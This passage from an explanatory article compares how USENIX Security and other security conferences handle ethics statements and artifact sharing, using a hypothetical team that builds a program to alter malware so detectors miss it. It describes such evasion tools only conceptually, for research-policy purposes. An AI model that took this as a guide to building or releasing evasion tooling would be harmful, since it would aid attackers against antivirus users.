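| Ethics discussion | Required | Required, normally as a stakeholder analysis | Strongly encouraged |
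| Statement on sharing | Required | Required | Required |
| Artifacts due | After acceptance, before the final paper | With the submission | Within three days of the submission deadline |
| Examples of reasons to withhold | Licensing | Licensing, harm to study subjects, attack methods before defences are deployed | Licensing, harm to study subjects, "adversarial risk" |

USENIX also dropped its category for replication papers, which check earlier results, after specifically inviting them in its 2026 call. The change may slightly weaken the incentive to repeat a study whose code is hard to obtain. USENIX was due to announce the first acceptances under the 2027 rules on December 3, 2026, so it is too early to know how reviewers interpret "adversarial risk".

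### One evasion paper under two sets of rules

Suppose a university team has built a program that alters malware until detectors miss it. The team also has 500 altered files, the results of scanning them with several antivirus products, and code for retraining a detector to catch more of them.

Under the 2026 rules, the team has to write an ethics appendix. Those affected include the antivirus companies, their customers, other researchers, the team itself and criminals who might want the program. The team has to consider its experiments as well as its publication plans. For example, if it scanned the files on VirusTotal, it gave antivirus companies new samples to learn from, but it also added 500 malicious files to a collection that many subscribers can search. The team then has to state which risks remain and argue that the study was worth doing and is worth publishing.

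Reviewers may also ask whether the team warned the antivirus companies. USENIX expected researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, unless they had convincing reasons to wait. Its guidelines do not settle whether a detector's tendency to miss certain files counts as a vulnerability, but a cautious team would assume it does. Since several companies are affected, the team could warn them through a coordinating organisation such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

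The conflict comes in the appendix on sharing. The team can publish the scan results and the retraining code, but it wants to withhold the program and the altered files because, it argues, antivirus companies have not yet deployed a defence. This reason fits a software flaw, which a patch removes, better than a weakness in a trained detector. Retraining may only reduce that kind of weakness, as with MalGuise. One reviewer might conclude that the exemption never expires, while another might regard the retrained detector as a defence and insist that the team share the code.

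The 2026 rules also gave the team a reason to withhold the program from reviewers. The call for papers made acceptance conditional on keeping anything authors supplied at submission publicly available. Read literally, this meant that showing reviewers the program committed the team to publishing it. The separate artifact instructions allowed an exception through restricted archives. They also let a committee test private material from accepted papers in confidence and certify that it worked and reproduced the results. Readers would then have some independent evidence for the claims without getting the program. But this test was optional and came after acceptance, so the original reviewers might have had to judge a program they had never run.

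The 2027 rules handle this part better. The team can cite adversarial risk, give the program to the reviewers and state that it will not become public. Reviewers can check whether it works but must keep it confidential. The team must still publish whatever it safely can, including the scan results and the retraining code. However, other researchers may never see the program, because the team no longer has to argue that defences are missing.

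Even confidential review carries a small risk. USENIX requires links that do not track who opens them, to protect reviewers' anonymity. The links must also work throughout the review, which lasted more than three months in the first 2027 cycle. If a reviewer shared a link, the authors would probably never find out. A team with an especially dangerous program might reasonably decide that this risk is too great. USENIX allows authors to withhold material from reviewers if they explain why they cannot submit it, but the examples it gives are legal constraints and confidentiality agreements, so it might not accept a safety argument.

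The team could also leave out the ethics appendix in 2027, though this would be unwise. Evasion studies are an established kind of research, which suggests a short discussion would be enough, but they can also carry the substantial risk that USENIX wants authors to examine closely. Without the appendix, reviewers would have only the team's brief reason for withholding the program. They might not learn whether the team had warned the antivirus companies or how it planned to handle requests for the code.

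USENIX does not define adversarial risk or say how much evidence authors need to claim it. A team could cite the risk to hide poor code, or to withhold a program that any competent attacker could rebuild in a week. Reviewers could ask what the release would add to the tools attackers already have, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend for open models, but the call does not require this. Brundage and colleagues left open who should assess risks before publication. At USENIX Security, the job has fallen largely to volunteer reviewers, who also judge whether the paper is correct, original and clearly written.

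Neither set of rules keeps the method itself secret. Authors may post a paper online during review and can publish it elsewhere if USENIX rejects it. An attacker who can rebuild the program from the description gains as much from an online draft as from an accepted paper.

### What the other three conferences require

Other venues apply similar principles but require different paperwork. ACM CCS 2026 required an open-science appendix for every paper, but an ethics section only for papers that raise concerns, such as those that involve user data or analyze real vulnerabilities. It accepted the danger of releasing attack methods "prematurely" as a reason to withhold them. It referred authors to USENIX's 2026 rules for detailed ethical guidance.

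ACM CCS also encouraged authors who could not share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted material that would still let reviewers assess the method. This suits malware research well. The Whetstones researchers planned to publish their attack program without the parts that would make it a weapon. The hypothetical team could likewise share the measurements that a detector takes from the altered files, since nobody can run the measurements as a program.

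As of early 2026, IEEE S&P and NDSS each had a research ethics committee, while ACM CCS left ethics review to the chairs of each subject area. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX Security was the only one of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. In their 2024 calls for papers, IEEE S&P and NDSS recommended discussing ethics where relevant and referred authors to the Menlo Report.

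These differences can affect whether a paper is accepted. One person told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Half of the interviewees complained that guidelines changed from year to year, even at the same conference. Authors often submit a rejected paper to another conference, so they may have to rewrite its ethics statement several times to suit different instructions.

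### Whether compulsory statements work

Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers between April 2025 and January 2026, while the compulsory rule was in force at USENIX Security. Ten were senior, most of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten were junior. Their opinions were divided.

Critics feared that authors would write the section only to comply with the rule. Two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the text. A senior researcher compared the rule to strict password policies, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. One programme chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because papers were rejected over formalities. Six interviewees thought some work, such as certain cryptography studies, did not need a detailed discussion. Two doubted that the benefits justified the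 effort, because few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

The first argument for requiring an ethics section is that it reaches authors who would otherwise write nothing. One interviewee said the worst problems arise in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". They will assume that an optional section is meant for someone else. More than half of the interviewees said that writing the section had helped them reflect on their work. The section also gives reviewers something to question and leaves a public record of how standards develop. Because an extra page is available, the burden on authors is small.

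Hantke and colleagues favor requiring an ethics analysis, with exceptions. They suggest turning the four parts of the 2026 analysis into a short checklist for every author to complete. Those who found no significant issue could certify that they were exempt from writing more. This would be harder to skip than the optional appendix for 2027 and less work than a full page. Whether it would reduce box-ticking is uncertain, because authors could also complete a checklist without much thought. Ben Stock, one of the study's four authors, also co-chaired the 2026 meeting that required the full analysis, so he was assessing a policy he had helped to run.

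The interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each view is, and only three participants listed malware among their research areas. Both this study and the analysis of the 1,154 papers examine what researchers say and write, not whether an ethics statement has ever changed what a team released or prevented any harm. Comparing artifacts from before and after 2025 could help show whether the statements affect what teams release.

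In malware research, the argument for requiring researchers to discuss misuse probably applies more to detectors than to attacks. Someone who builds an evasion tool can hardly overlook misuse, and the MalGuise and ALIBI papers discuss it at length. Someone who trains a detector may see the work as purely protective and publish the model without considering that attackers can test their malware on it. Sophos AI, for example, said little about the detectors it released with SOREL-20M. Under the 2027 rules, researchers who submit a detector paper must still list all their artifacts and publish them by default, but they no longer have to write down who else might use them.
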